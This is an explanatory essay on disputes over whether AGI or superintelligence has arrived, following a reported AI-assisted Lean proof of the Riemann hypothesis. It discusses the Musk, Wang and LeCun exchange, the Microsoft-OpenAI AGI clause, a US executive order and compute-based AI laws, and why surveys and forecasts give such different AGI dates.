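Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of his own checks on the day of the announcement. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules of the code compiled and that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. He ran the checks with Claude Code, which may sound as if Claude was marking its own work. But the checkers are ordinary programs that accept or reject a proof mechanically, and many other people got the same result. The Clay institute had not decided about the prize by 4 December, according to Forshaw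 (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

The checks don't show how much of the proof was Claude's. In the note, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says that he had the idea of combining two methods from a simpler problem and found the right setting for them, but that after that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Claude suggested how long a certain chain of constructions should be, which he expected to astonish other mathematicians. *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mint, 2026) reports that he also admits to publishing the argument before mastering the mathematics around it. His account is plausible, but he is an Anthropic employee who gave it shortly before the company's stock market debut, and nobody can check it with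 a program.

### Has superintelligence arrived?

Elon Musk, whose companies also develop AI, wrote on X on 22 November, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity" (quoted in Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns*). The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI far surpasses people and speeds up its own progress. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), Musk didn't say which model he meant or give specific evidence, though he was replying to a post about the Riemann hypothesis.

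Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made the more cautious claim that superintelligence "is arriving" (Lichtenberg 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*), and gave more argument for it. The Hindustan Times sets out his reasoning. In late 2024 an AI model did extremely well on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils. Wang takes this to show that AI already had enough raw intelligence for everyday engineering and business, but lacked knowledge of particular fields, context and know-how. He regards proving the Riemann hypothesis as the greatest intellectual feat in history, and calls discovering the atomic bomb "a homework problem" in comparison. So he concludes that AI now has more than enough raw intelligence for almost every field.

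This argument assumes that one scale of difficulty covers all fields, so that a system able to do the hardest thing on it can do everything easier. Benchmark scores support a general factor among language models, but the evidence comes mostly from short tests on a computer. Mathematics is also unusual because a program can check with certainty whether a proof is right. The builders of the atomic bomb had to find out how real materials behaved, and reasoning could not have replaced all of their experiments. Wang partly allows for this by mentioning know-how, but if know-how is what most fields still require, a proof in number theory is weak evidence about how soon AI will master them.

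Yann LeCun, who left Meta in 2025 to found his own company, replied to Musk the same day. According to NDTV (2026), he wrote that we supposedly have superintelligence but still don't have "level-5" self-driving, meaning cars that can drive themselves wherever a person could. He said most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while Musk has billions of hours of training data. He also said no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training, and called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence".

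LeCun was already using this standard in April 2024, so he didn't invent it to belittle the proof. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI boss slams Elon Musk* reports that he used it against Musk's forecast that AI could be smarter than people by 2026, saying that AI systems smarter than humans could learn to drive in under a day.

NDTV also relays readers' objection that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. This is fair, because Chollet's formula would count those years too. But 17 years contain only about 100,000 waking hours, less than a ten-thousandth of the billions of hours of data that LeCun attributes to Musk. The teenager still needs far less training, even if Musk's engineers use only a small part of their data.

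The other reader thought it didn't matter what we call "level-5", because superhuman self-driving cars are already carrying customers. This is a small verbal dispute within the larger one. A car might be safer than human drivers in certain cities but unable to cross a mountain pass in the snow. If today's cars are like this, LeCun and the reader are both right about them.

### The same exchange without the word

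Musk and LeCun didn't define superintelligence, so we can only infer what they meant. Musk may have meant a system that can solve an intellectual problem that had defeated every human. LeCun seems to require a system that can also match people at ordinary physical skills and learn them as quickly. If we separate these two senses with subscripts, as Chalmers does, both men could agree that Claude is superintelligent₁ and that nothing is yet superintelligent₂, so they sound opposed only because they used the same word for both senses.

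The table lists statements that don't use the word and says whether the people involved still seem to disagree about them.

| Statement | Does anyone still disagree? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| There is a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude helped find it | Apparently not; LeCun's reply didn't dispute it | The proof checkers settled whether it is correct |
| No car can yet drive itself everywhere a person could | Probably not | Test drives in places and weather of a sceptic's choosing |
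| Skill at mathematics will soon carry over to most other intellectual work | Wang expects it to; LeCun probably doesn't | Work in many fields that clients or experts judge |
| AI will soon be able to do all AI research | Wang expects this; LeCun thinks progress needs new methods | A deadline, and a better model made without human researchers |
| Larger language models could lead to robots that learn as easily as children | LeCun doubts it | A robot that learns new household tasks after a child's amount of practice |
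| People could keep control of AI that improves itself without limits | Wang finds this hard to imagine | No safe experiment would settle it, but people have to decide what to do |

The first two rows cover nearly all the evidence that Musk and LeCun exchanged. The disagreements that matter are in the other four rows, and neither side gave much evidence about them. For instance, a self-driving car that failed in the snow wouldn't show whether AI can do AI research, because a researcher doesn't need to drive.

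The question about mathematics is perhaps the most useful one to put in plain words. Understanding AI suggests that AI might be able to solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. Yudkowsky, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". These views are compatible, since there is no definite test of a good wedding, but they leave open whether AI research can be definitely tested, as a proof can. Developers can measure a new model's test scores immediately, but as the Diogenes problem shows, a better score doesn't always mean a better model. Yudkowsky thinks that improving AI is testable enough to be dangerous, and people can disagree with him about that without mentioning superintelligence.

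Musk's post contains no prediction that a later event could contradict. Wang's claims about AI research would need a date, because "soon" can always mean a bit later. LeCun said in June that we would not have "a country of geniuses in a data center next year", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). His prediction has a date and avoids the disputed word, but it would fail Yudkowsky's test because "genius" is just as disputable. Someone who thinks Claude is superintelligent could say the country already exists.

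Forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis itself had none of these problems. They were wrong, and no one had to argue about what the question meant to find that out. In July, forecasters on Metaculus expected a solution in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement they expected one around 2035. Mowshowitz points out that many of them don't update their numbers often, so they may have expected it sooner, though not in 2026.

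### The case for dropping the term

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in "AGI Is Not a Milestone" (2025) that an announcement of AGI would not help anyone decide what to do, including businesses making plans and governments choosing safety measures. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, where everyone could see that the first test had worked and the consequences followed quickly. They think AI will affect the economy gradually, however capable it becomes, because businesses have to reorganise their work and build products around it.

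Wang and Yudkowsky would reject this last part. If AI could take over AI research, its abilities might improve much faster than they do now, so reaching that point would be a real milestone. But "AI that can do AI research" would be a more accurate name for it than "AGI". Someone who thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are far too relaxed about the pace of change can therefore still accept that "AGI" is a poor name for the milestone to watch for.

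Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August 2025 that AGI wasn't a very useful term because different people and companies define it differently. A year later, OpenAI's president was welcoming reporters to the AGI era. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, observes that OpenAI questions the term while raising money on the promise of building AGI. Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) makes a similar complaint about Meta's use of "superintelligence" for its AI team, calling the label "really just marketing". These commercial motives are a good reason to ask what a company means by a term, but they don't show that the term is useless to everyone else.

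Another complaint is that definitions of AGI hide choices about what is worth having. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) call intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning one that both describes and evaluates. Health is another example. Calling someone healthy partly describes their body and partly judges it to be in a good state, so people with different ideas of a good state will disagree about who is healthy. Similarly, people who define AGI have to decide which abilities deserve to count. They may include only work that earns money, leave out anything that needs a body, or ignore how a machine gets its results.

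Blili-Hamelin and colleagues show that value judgements enter definitions of AGI even when researchers aim to be neutral. The DeepMind team behind the levels of AGI wanted a common language for comparing models, but its preference for tasks that people value is a judgement about what matters. A choice of tasks doesn't always reflect what researchers value most, though. They may test office work because it is easy to test, while thinking that caring for a child at home is more valuable. Still, the choice affects what companies build, so it helps to recognise it as a choice.

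Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mainly want people to state the values in a definition openly and to let more people take part in the choice. They don't regard the values themselves as a flaw. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a later paper by some of the same people, argues for dropping AGI as a goal altogether. It warns of an "illusion of consensus", in which researchers who share a word assume they share an aim. It also warns of "generality debt", which builds up when people call a system general and put off deciding what it is for, whom it should serve and how to test it. A team that says it is building a system to read X-rays in rural clinics has to answer those questions at the start.

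### A procedure for choosing a definition

Aguilera Briones does not propose dropping the term or giving it one true meaning. He has designed a procedure for institutions, such as governments, that have to decide whether somebody else's definition is fit for public use. It rates each definition on five criteria and then examines who has power over it:

- who wrote the definition
- who profits from a particular verdict
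- who certifies that a system meets it
- whether outsiders can verify the result
- who may change it later

He tried this on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held under definitions based on performance, but not under DeepMind's levels, tests of human mental abilities or measures of learning efficiency. It could not be judged under definitions based on paid work, because the evidence about replacing workers was missing. People who think the term has no clear content declined to answer.

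That pattern is not surprising, because "outperforms an adult on many tasks" is already nearly a performance-based definition. Aguilera Briones also chose the definitions and did all the scoring himself, and he says the procedure can't be called validated until other people apply it. Two officials might give the same definition different ratings. Because the procedure is for rating definitions, not machines, officials can't use it to determine whether a system that meets the chosen definition will be dangerous or useful.

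The questions about power are the most valuable part, as the events of November show. The people who checked the Riemann proof used criteria published eight days before the announcement, and anyone with a computer and enough patience could repeat their checks. Musk announced superintelligence without a criterion, so nobody else could check his claim. If he had given one, his financial interest in AI would matter much less, just as Alpöge's job at Anthropic matters little to whether the proof is correct.

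### Arguing about how to use a word

In a 2013 paper, the philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell gave the main reply to people who dismiss verbal disputes. One of their examples is an argument about whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete, which came up when journalists were ranking the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. Both sides knew that he was a horse and how fast he had run. Plunkett and Sundell think that, even if the two sides meant different things by "athlete", they were arguing about what the word ought to mean, given that we use it to decide whom to admire and honour. They call this "metalinguistic negotiation" and regard it as a real disagreement, even when the speakers don't notice that they are discussing a word.

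On this view, LeCun may have been defending a way of using "superintelligence". If people hear that superintelligence has arrived, some will assume that machines can do everything better than humans can. They might give up training for jobs that AI can't do, or invest in robots that don't work. So LeCun would have a good reason to reserve the word for systems that can also cope with the physical world. Musk, or someone who shares Wang's fears, could answer that this narrower use would make people complacent about systems that are dangerous even though they can't drive.

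Coining two new words would not end that disagreement, because "superintelligent" gets attention that "superintelligent₁" wouldn't. New words also wouldn't settle a dispute about what counts as AGI when a contract or law uses the term. Plunkett and Sundell show that a dispute can be verbal in Chalmers's sense and still be worth having.

Their reply justifies only part of the debate. If people are negotiating how to use a word, the relevant evidence is about the effects of using it each way. LeCun would need to show that people draw false conclusions when they hear "superintelligence", perhaps by asking them what they think such a system can do. More facts about cars wouldn't help. People who argue about AGI rarely offer such evidence. Instead, they cite test scores and failures, as though enough of these would show what the word really means.

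The reply is also weak when nothing depends on the shared word. Researchers comparing two models in a technical paper can report how each did on mathematics, memory and freelance work. If they disagree about which model is closer to AGI, they can leave that comparison out of the paper without losing anything.

### The Bay Area

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, has compared AGI to the San Francisco Bay Area, which is a clear destination from far away but becomes vague when you arrive. A driver who leaves Chicago for the Bay Area knows to go west. At Vacaville, about fifty miles from San Francisco, it is unclear whether she has arrived. An official map might include the town, while a San Francisco resident might not. She now needs an address, but that doesn't mean "the Bay Area" was useless as a destination when she set out.

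In 2002, the term "AGI" was useful for directing researchers towards systems that could learn many kinds of task instead of better chess programs, and they didn't need an exact threshold to pursue that aim. "Cure cancer" has similarly guided research for decades, although cancer is many diseases and doctors don't agree on when a patient counts as cured. Researchers make progress by measuring survival for particular tumours, without debating whether cancer in general has been cured.

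But the comparison doesn't justify arguing about whether AGI has arrived. If AGI, like the Bay Area, has no exact boundary, there will be a long period in which competent people can reasonably say either yes or no, and more evidence about the systems won't settle the question. At that point it is more useful to ask which specific capability one wants, such as keeping a small company's accounts for a year without supervision.

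Progress toward AGI may also be harder to judge than progress toward the Bay Area. Someone who reaches Oakland is also close to San Francisco, but the uneven abilities of real systems suggest that the abilities people associate with AGI are not grouped so closely. It once seemed reasonable to expect them to arrive together, so that a machine able to prove the Riemann hypothesis would long since have been able to tidy a kitchen. If the unevenness continues, "roughly in the direction of AGI" will become a less informative description, because developers can get closer to some of these abilities without getting closer to the others.

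LeCun's own plans show that the vague term can still hide a useful disagreement about research direction. He told an audience in June that better language models are "kind of a slow way" to human-level AI, and that his company is building systems that learn to predict the consequences of actions in the real world. Investors have put $1.03 billion into this approach. He and language model developers can disagree about how to reach human-level AI with only a rough idea of what it is, and the results should show who was right in a few years.

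### When a dispute is empty

A dispute about AGI is empty when its outcome would not change any prediction, decision or value. One can test this by asking each person what they would expect, do or care about differently if they accepted the other's verdict. People who can't name anything have no reason to continue the dispute, however strongly they feel about the word.

Under this rule, two people's dispute about whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI is empty if they accept all of its test results, agree about which jobs they would trust it with, and expect the same progress next year. Brockman and Marcus probably don't agree on all of this, since Marcus's bet with Brundage suggests that he expects slower progress. But the judges of that bet can decide it without knowing what AGI is.

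The rule differs from Chalmers's test because a verbal dispute can have consequences. Suppose two friends bet each other $100 on whether AGI will arrive by 2028 and forget to define it. Their dispute isn't empty, because a payment depends on what the word means. But they should settle it by working out what they meant when they made the bet, or cancel the bet. Another benchmark result would help only if the benchmark measures what they meant. They could have avoided the dispute by writing down the criterion beforehand, and the same remedy applies when the stakes are much larger.

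Almost anyone can claim that a dispute has consequences, so a claimed consequence should count only if it depends on how the dispute is settled and not on facts that both sides already accept. A government might say that it must know whether a model is AGI before it decides on safety rules. If it is worried that the model could attack computer networks, it can test for that. The result would justify the same rules whether or not the model was AGI, so the dispute about the label would still be empty.

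The hardest cases are those where people agree about everything a machine will do, as Feser and Chen perhaps do. Their dispute over whether computers really reason might still be more than verbal, because "reasoning" could be one of Chalmers's bedrock concepts. Whether the dispute is empty depends on what they would conclude from the answer. The answer matters to someone who thinks that we owe consideration to anything that truly reasons, but not to an employer who only needs contracts read.

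## What the label decides in contracts, law and forecasts

A dispute about what counts as "AGI" has consequences if a contract, a law or a forecast depends on that label. For nearly seven years, Microsoft's very large contract with OpenAI included a rule that Microsoft could lose rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI had built AGI. The companies dropped the rule in April 2026, a few months before OpenAI's president said that AGI had arrived. Legislators have mostly avoided the term, and forecasters have used it for such different things that their predicted dates are hard to compare.

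### The AGI clause

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, putting in $1 billion. OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, which implied that the licence would not cover AGI itself (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The obvious definition to apply was the one in OpenAI's Charter, which describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under OpenAI's rules, its own board would determine when the company had reached AGI (Fortune, 2024).

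The company that stood to gain from declaring AGI therefore also had the power to declare it. Landymore's *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking* summarises Wall Street Journal reporting that OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI when they released a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. That would have been an example of the Diogenes problem, since such an agent might be unable to do most other paid work. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, described a company claiming an AGI milestone for itself as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Some of his executives had thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable" from the start, but Microsoft accepted it because the company was so far behind in AI.

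In 2023 the companies added a profit threshold for AGI. They never published it, and press accounts differ. Willison quotes a report by The Information that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Landymore puts the sum at roughly $92 billion and calls the condition "sufficient AGI". According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems also had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work, so the threshold supplemented the Charter's definition.

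### What a profit threshold measures

The profit threshold was a reasonable way to decide when investors had received enough. OpenAI had capped how much its early investors could earn, and it made sense to free the company from some of its obligations around the time it could pay those investors in full. That decision doesn't require knowing how intelligent a system is. The threshold works much less well as a definition of AGI, because profit depends on prices, costs and competition as well as on what a system can do.

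Suppose 500 million people pay $20 a month for an AI service that costs $96 billion a year to run. The company takes in $120 billion a year and keeps $24 billion, so its total profit reaches $100 billion in a little over four years. Then a rival offers an equally good service for $10, and the company has to match the price. It now takes in $60 billion a year, loses $36 billion and never reaches the threshold, although its system works exactly as well as before.

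A narrow system could pass the $100 billion test, because a program that only designed drugs might earn that much if patents let its owner charge enough. A system that could do any job might fail because its owner gave it away or the law kept it out of most workplaces.

Landymore reports that OpenAI's systems only had to be capable of making the profits. This helps with the second problem, since a system that its owner gives away might still be capable of making them. But judging that capability requires assuming a price, a number of customers and a period of time. A product that makes $1 billion a year could earn $100 billion in a century. With generous assumptions, OpenAI could have met the threshold long before Microsoft received most of the money.

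### From an expert panel to no clause

The companies changed the process in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that if OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 in any case, even for models built after AGI, so it had less to lose than before. But several valuable things still depended on AGI:

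- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its exclusive right to host the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models, would last only until AGI.
- OpenAI would stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft once the panel had verified AGI.
- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods at the same point, or in 2030 if that came first.

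A panel removes the conflict of interest, but it still needs a definition, and the announcement didn't include one. Scientific American asked how the experts would decide. In a joint statement on Microsoft's blog in February 2026, the companies confirmed only that the contractual definition and the process had not changed. If the experts had applied the Charter's wording, they would have had to choose between readings that lead to opposite conclusions about the same system, and each company would have had a financial reason to argue for one of them.

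The October agreement also set limits on computing power, which would apply to Microsoft's models if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop its own AGI before OpenAI had declared AGI. These limits are easier to check than whether a model is AGI, which the companies could dispute for years, because they can look up how many chips ran for how long.

In April 2026 the companies signed new terms (Microsoft 2026; OpenAI 2026). Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft no longer shares revenue with OpenAI, but OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reports the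 same. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that there is no longer a panel and that OpenAI has no duty to announce reaching AGI.

OpenAI and Microsoft had not agreed on what AGI was. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, they reopened the contract because OpenAI wanted to sell through Amazon's cloud. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty." Microsoft evidently thought it was worth giving up exclusivity to stop depending on the term "AGI".

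The April terms still seem to be in force in December 2026. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reports that Microsoft earned $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI between July and September, nearly 11 per cent of its sales. The figure doesn't separate shared revenue from payments for cloud services. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI had fallen to 24 per cent. Under the April terms, no payment between the companies depended on whether Brockman was right when he said in September that he thought "we're there". OpenAI no longer had a contractual reason to declare AGI early, but nobody was responsible for checking the claim.

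Observer's *The Real Stakes Behind Elon Musk’s Showdown with Sam Altman* (2026) reports that Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later sued it, wanted a court to determine whether its models, including GPT-4, were approaching AGI, because Microsoft's commercial agreements excluded AGI. "Approaching" is even harder to judge than "reached", since it requires knowing both where the threshold is and how to measure the distance to it. The new Microsoft deal, announced as the trial began, weakened this part of his case. A jury rejected the lawsuit in May, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026).

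### A new word for an old definition

Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents (The White House, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). A week earlier, Trump had told the United Nations that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*.

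Under the executive order, "Super Intelligence" means for now what "artificial intelligence" means in an existing statute, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), according to Arnold & Porter's guide to the order, *What's In A Name?* (2026). *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), by Wiley, another law firm, summarises that definition as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments.

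This definition requires neither breadth nor any particular level of ability. A spam filter predicts which messages are unwanted, and Deep Blue decided on chess moves, so both would count as "super intelligence" under the US government's order. Citing the order as evidence that superintelligence had arrived would be the mistake Ng warned about, of reaching a goal by redefining it.

The order shows how little a label does by itself. It changed only the word, so every federal law about AI covered the same systems on 30 September as on 28 September. The order places no duties on private companies and sets no penalties, though Trump later posted that the White House considers anyone who still says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". An argument about whether a spam filter is really super intelligence would therefore be empty under federal law.

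The new name could still mislead people. A patient who reads in an agency's report that her hospital uses super intelligence to schedule appointments may imagine something far more capable than a scheduling program. Wiley also expects problems if federal language differs from the terms in state laws and international standards. Arnold & Porter suggest that companies dealing with the government word new proposals carefully, because the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms. But they see reasons to keep the old terms when citing existing laws and contracts.

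The order also gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to send Trump a proposed legal definition of "Super Intelligence" and to assess whether it should modify, expand or replace the statutory definition of AI. No text of the proposal seems to have become public by early December, and the order doesn't require publication, so outsiders can't tell whether Kratsios met the deadline. Only Congress can change the statute. If it narrowed or broadened the definition, some products would fall outside the existing AI laws or come under them for the first time.

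### A ban that depends on a definition

Six days before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law that uses almost the same word for something very different. Their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines artificial superintelligence as AI that shows, or could easily be modified to show, capabilities that "match or exceed" human ones "across a broad range of domains or tasks". AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity would also count. The bill would ban the development and deployment of such systems and create a federal agency to supervise their destruction. Penalties would include up to 20 years in prison.

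"Match or exceed" across a "broad range" is close to what many people mean by AGI and well below what most mean by superintelligence. Some products on sale today might be illegal under this definition if the *Nature* comment by Chen and colleagues is right that current models already have human-level intelligence, but perhaps none would be if Marcus is right about how much GPT-6 Astra still can't do. A developer would have to know how broad the range is before deciding whether to train the next model, and the summary doesn't specify that.

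*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, describes the definition as covering a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. Under that wording, a system that only equalled people would be legal, but the summary's wording would ban it. A court probably won't have to settle the difference, because the bill has little chance in Congress, according to the report. The part of the definition about disempowering humanity fits the sponsors' fears better, because it doesn't depend on how a system compares with people at other tasks. But testers would need indirect evidence of whether a system could overthrow a government, because they couldn't let it try.

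### Laws that count computing power

The European Union's AI Act and the main state laws in the US avoid the terms AGI and superintelligence. The EU regulates "general-purpose AI models", defined as those that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This is still vague, so the European Commission added a rule of thumb in 2025. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 calculations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Models with a narrow range of uses are exempt, so a model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, even if its training exceeded the limit.

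The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses "systemic risk", and it gives the developer extra duties such as testing for dangers and reporting serious incidents. California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations if they are designed for generality of output. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26. These laws describe a model's breadth in words and use the amount of training computation as a stand-in for its level of ability.

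A common estimate of the number of calculations used to train a language model is six times its number of parameters times the number of training tokens. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 calculations. That total is above the European threshold for systemic risk and below California's threshold.

Legislators like thresholds based on training compute for practical reasons. A developer can calculate the compute before training begins, whereas nobody knows a model's abilities until the model exists. Two accountants who look at the same records should get nearly the same figure. A threshold also spares small companies, because only a few firms can pay for so much computing. And compute is somewhat related to ability, since larger models with more training data have usually been better at nearly everything.

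But that connection has weakened. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses 37 billion of its adjustable numbers at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion fragments of text, so by the same estimate its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations. A month later DeepSeek turned it into a reasoning model, R1, that rivalled OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek did this with about a third of the computing at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

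A count of training calculations also leaves out changes made after training. When OpenAI changed two settings in the software around GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's score on ARC-AGI-3 tripled without further training. A developer who wants to avoid the rules can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or stop training just short of the threshold. The count can also overstate a model's capability. LLaMa-3.1-405B will always be above the European threshold, although newer and cheaper models have overtaken it.

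The laws allow for some of this. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, the developer of a model above it can argue that the model isn't one, and the Commission can change the number. California requires a yearly review of its definitions, starting in 2027. Errors also do fairly little harm, since a harmless model that crosses the threshold mostly means extra testing and paperwork for its developer. A crude measure is good enough for deciding who has to report to a regulator, but it would be a poor basis for sending someone to prison or taking away a licence worth billions of dollars. The Sanders bill and the old AGI clause attached consequences of that size to definitions harder to apply than a count of calculations.

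### One survey, two dates

Definitions also affect forecasts, and the best evidence comes from a survey of 2,778 researchers by the research group AI Impacts in autumn 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, January 2024) reports the results. AI Impacts asked some researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about the "full automation of labor", defined as the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

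The researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2047. For full automation of labour the date was 2116.

The 69-year gap is hard to justify from the definitions. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence. The groups were assigned at random, so a difference in pessimism between them is unlikely to explain the gap.

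The wording probably made people think differently. Those asked about labour began by considering particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and then had to name one that would be among the last for machines to take over. It is easier to doubt that a machine could replace a surgeon than that it could do "every task", because that phrase brings nothing definite to mind. Someone who imagines a whole job may also include responsibilities that don't appear on any list of tasks.

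Opinions about the technology have changed too. When AI Impacts ran the survey in 2022, the dates were 2060 and 2164. A year later, after ChatGPT had come out, the first was 13 years earlier and the second 48 years earlier. Those are big changes, but in both surveys the choice of question made a larger difference to the date than that year did.

### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus has two well-known questions about AGI. Each requires a single system to meet four criteria, and the system must be unified enough to do things like explain its own answers.

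| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner silver medal | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, and judges who try to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | An average of 90% on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each |
| Mathematics or programming | As good as the top quarter of students on the SAT mathematics section, after seeing fewer than ten SAT exams in training | 90% on interview-level programming problems, at the first attempt |
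| Games or physical skill | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from instructions written for people |

Forecasters have long expected the second system to arrive several years after the first. The model car task probably accounts for much of the difference, because language models are much better at written exams than robots are at delicate assembly. A forecaster who thinks robotics will take another ten years could give very different dates for the two questions while expecting steady progress in everything else.

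Some criteria are odd tests of what their author presumably cared about. The "weakly general" criteria limit the number of SAT exams in a system's training data to stop it from passing by memorising old papers, which is sensible. But nearly every large language model has been trained on far more than ten SAT exams, because they are all over the internet. A model could help to prove the Riemann hypothesis and still not qualify, unless somebody trained a special version without the exams. The limit could now delay the date when a system qualifies, for a reason unrelated to ability.

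A question with several criteria also resolves only when the last one is met. If each of four criteria independently has an 80 per cent chance of being met by 2030, the chance that all four are met by then is 0.8^4, or about 41 per cent. If the same breakthrough would meet all four at once, the chance is 80 per cent. Forecasters who agree about each criterion can therefore disagree about the chance of meeting all four if they differ on whether the abilities will arrive together.

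In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, instead of listing criteria for AGI. The question has a clear answer if Bostrom states his view, but participants had to predict how he would use the word as well as how AI would progress. Forecasting the verdict of Microsoft and OpenAI's panel would have posed the same difficulty, since it would have partly meant predicting how the panellists would understand the contract.

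### Legg's minimal AGI

Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who suggested the name "AGI" to Goertzel, defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive tasks that people typically can. In a Google DeepMind podcast in December 2025, he gave it a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028, a date he has kept to for more than a decade. "Full AGI", which he expected some years later, would cover everything human minds can achieve, including the best work of exceptional scientists and composers. The distinction is useful because critics often reject claims about minimal AGI by pointing to something only full AGI could do.

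Legg also described how to test for minimal AGI. Testers first give the system a large set of cognitive tasks on which typical human performance is known. If it passes, a second team spends a month or two looking for a cognitive task that an ordinary person can do and the system can't. If they find none, the system counts as minimal AGI. The second stage is a good defence against the Diogenes problem, because a team looks for counterexamples before anyone announces a result. Like Chollet's standard, the test still depends on how hard people look. It also depends on what counts as "typical" and what counts as cognitive. A team that counted caring for a garden as partly cognitive would fail systems that another team would pass.

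### How much of the spread is definitional?

The forecasts with exact dates differ by nearly a century.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2025 | An agent does the cognitive things people typically can | 2028 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | 2116 |

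The first and last dates are 88 years apart, and 69 of those years separate the answers to two questions that AI Impacts put to randomly chosen groups from the same population. Nearly four-fifths of the spread can therefore arise without any difference in who is forecasting or when. This is a rough measure, because dates so far ahead depend on the curves that the survey team fitted to each person's answers, and a different kind of curve could easily move the 2116 date by decades.

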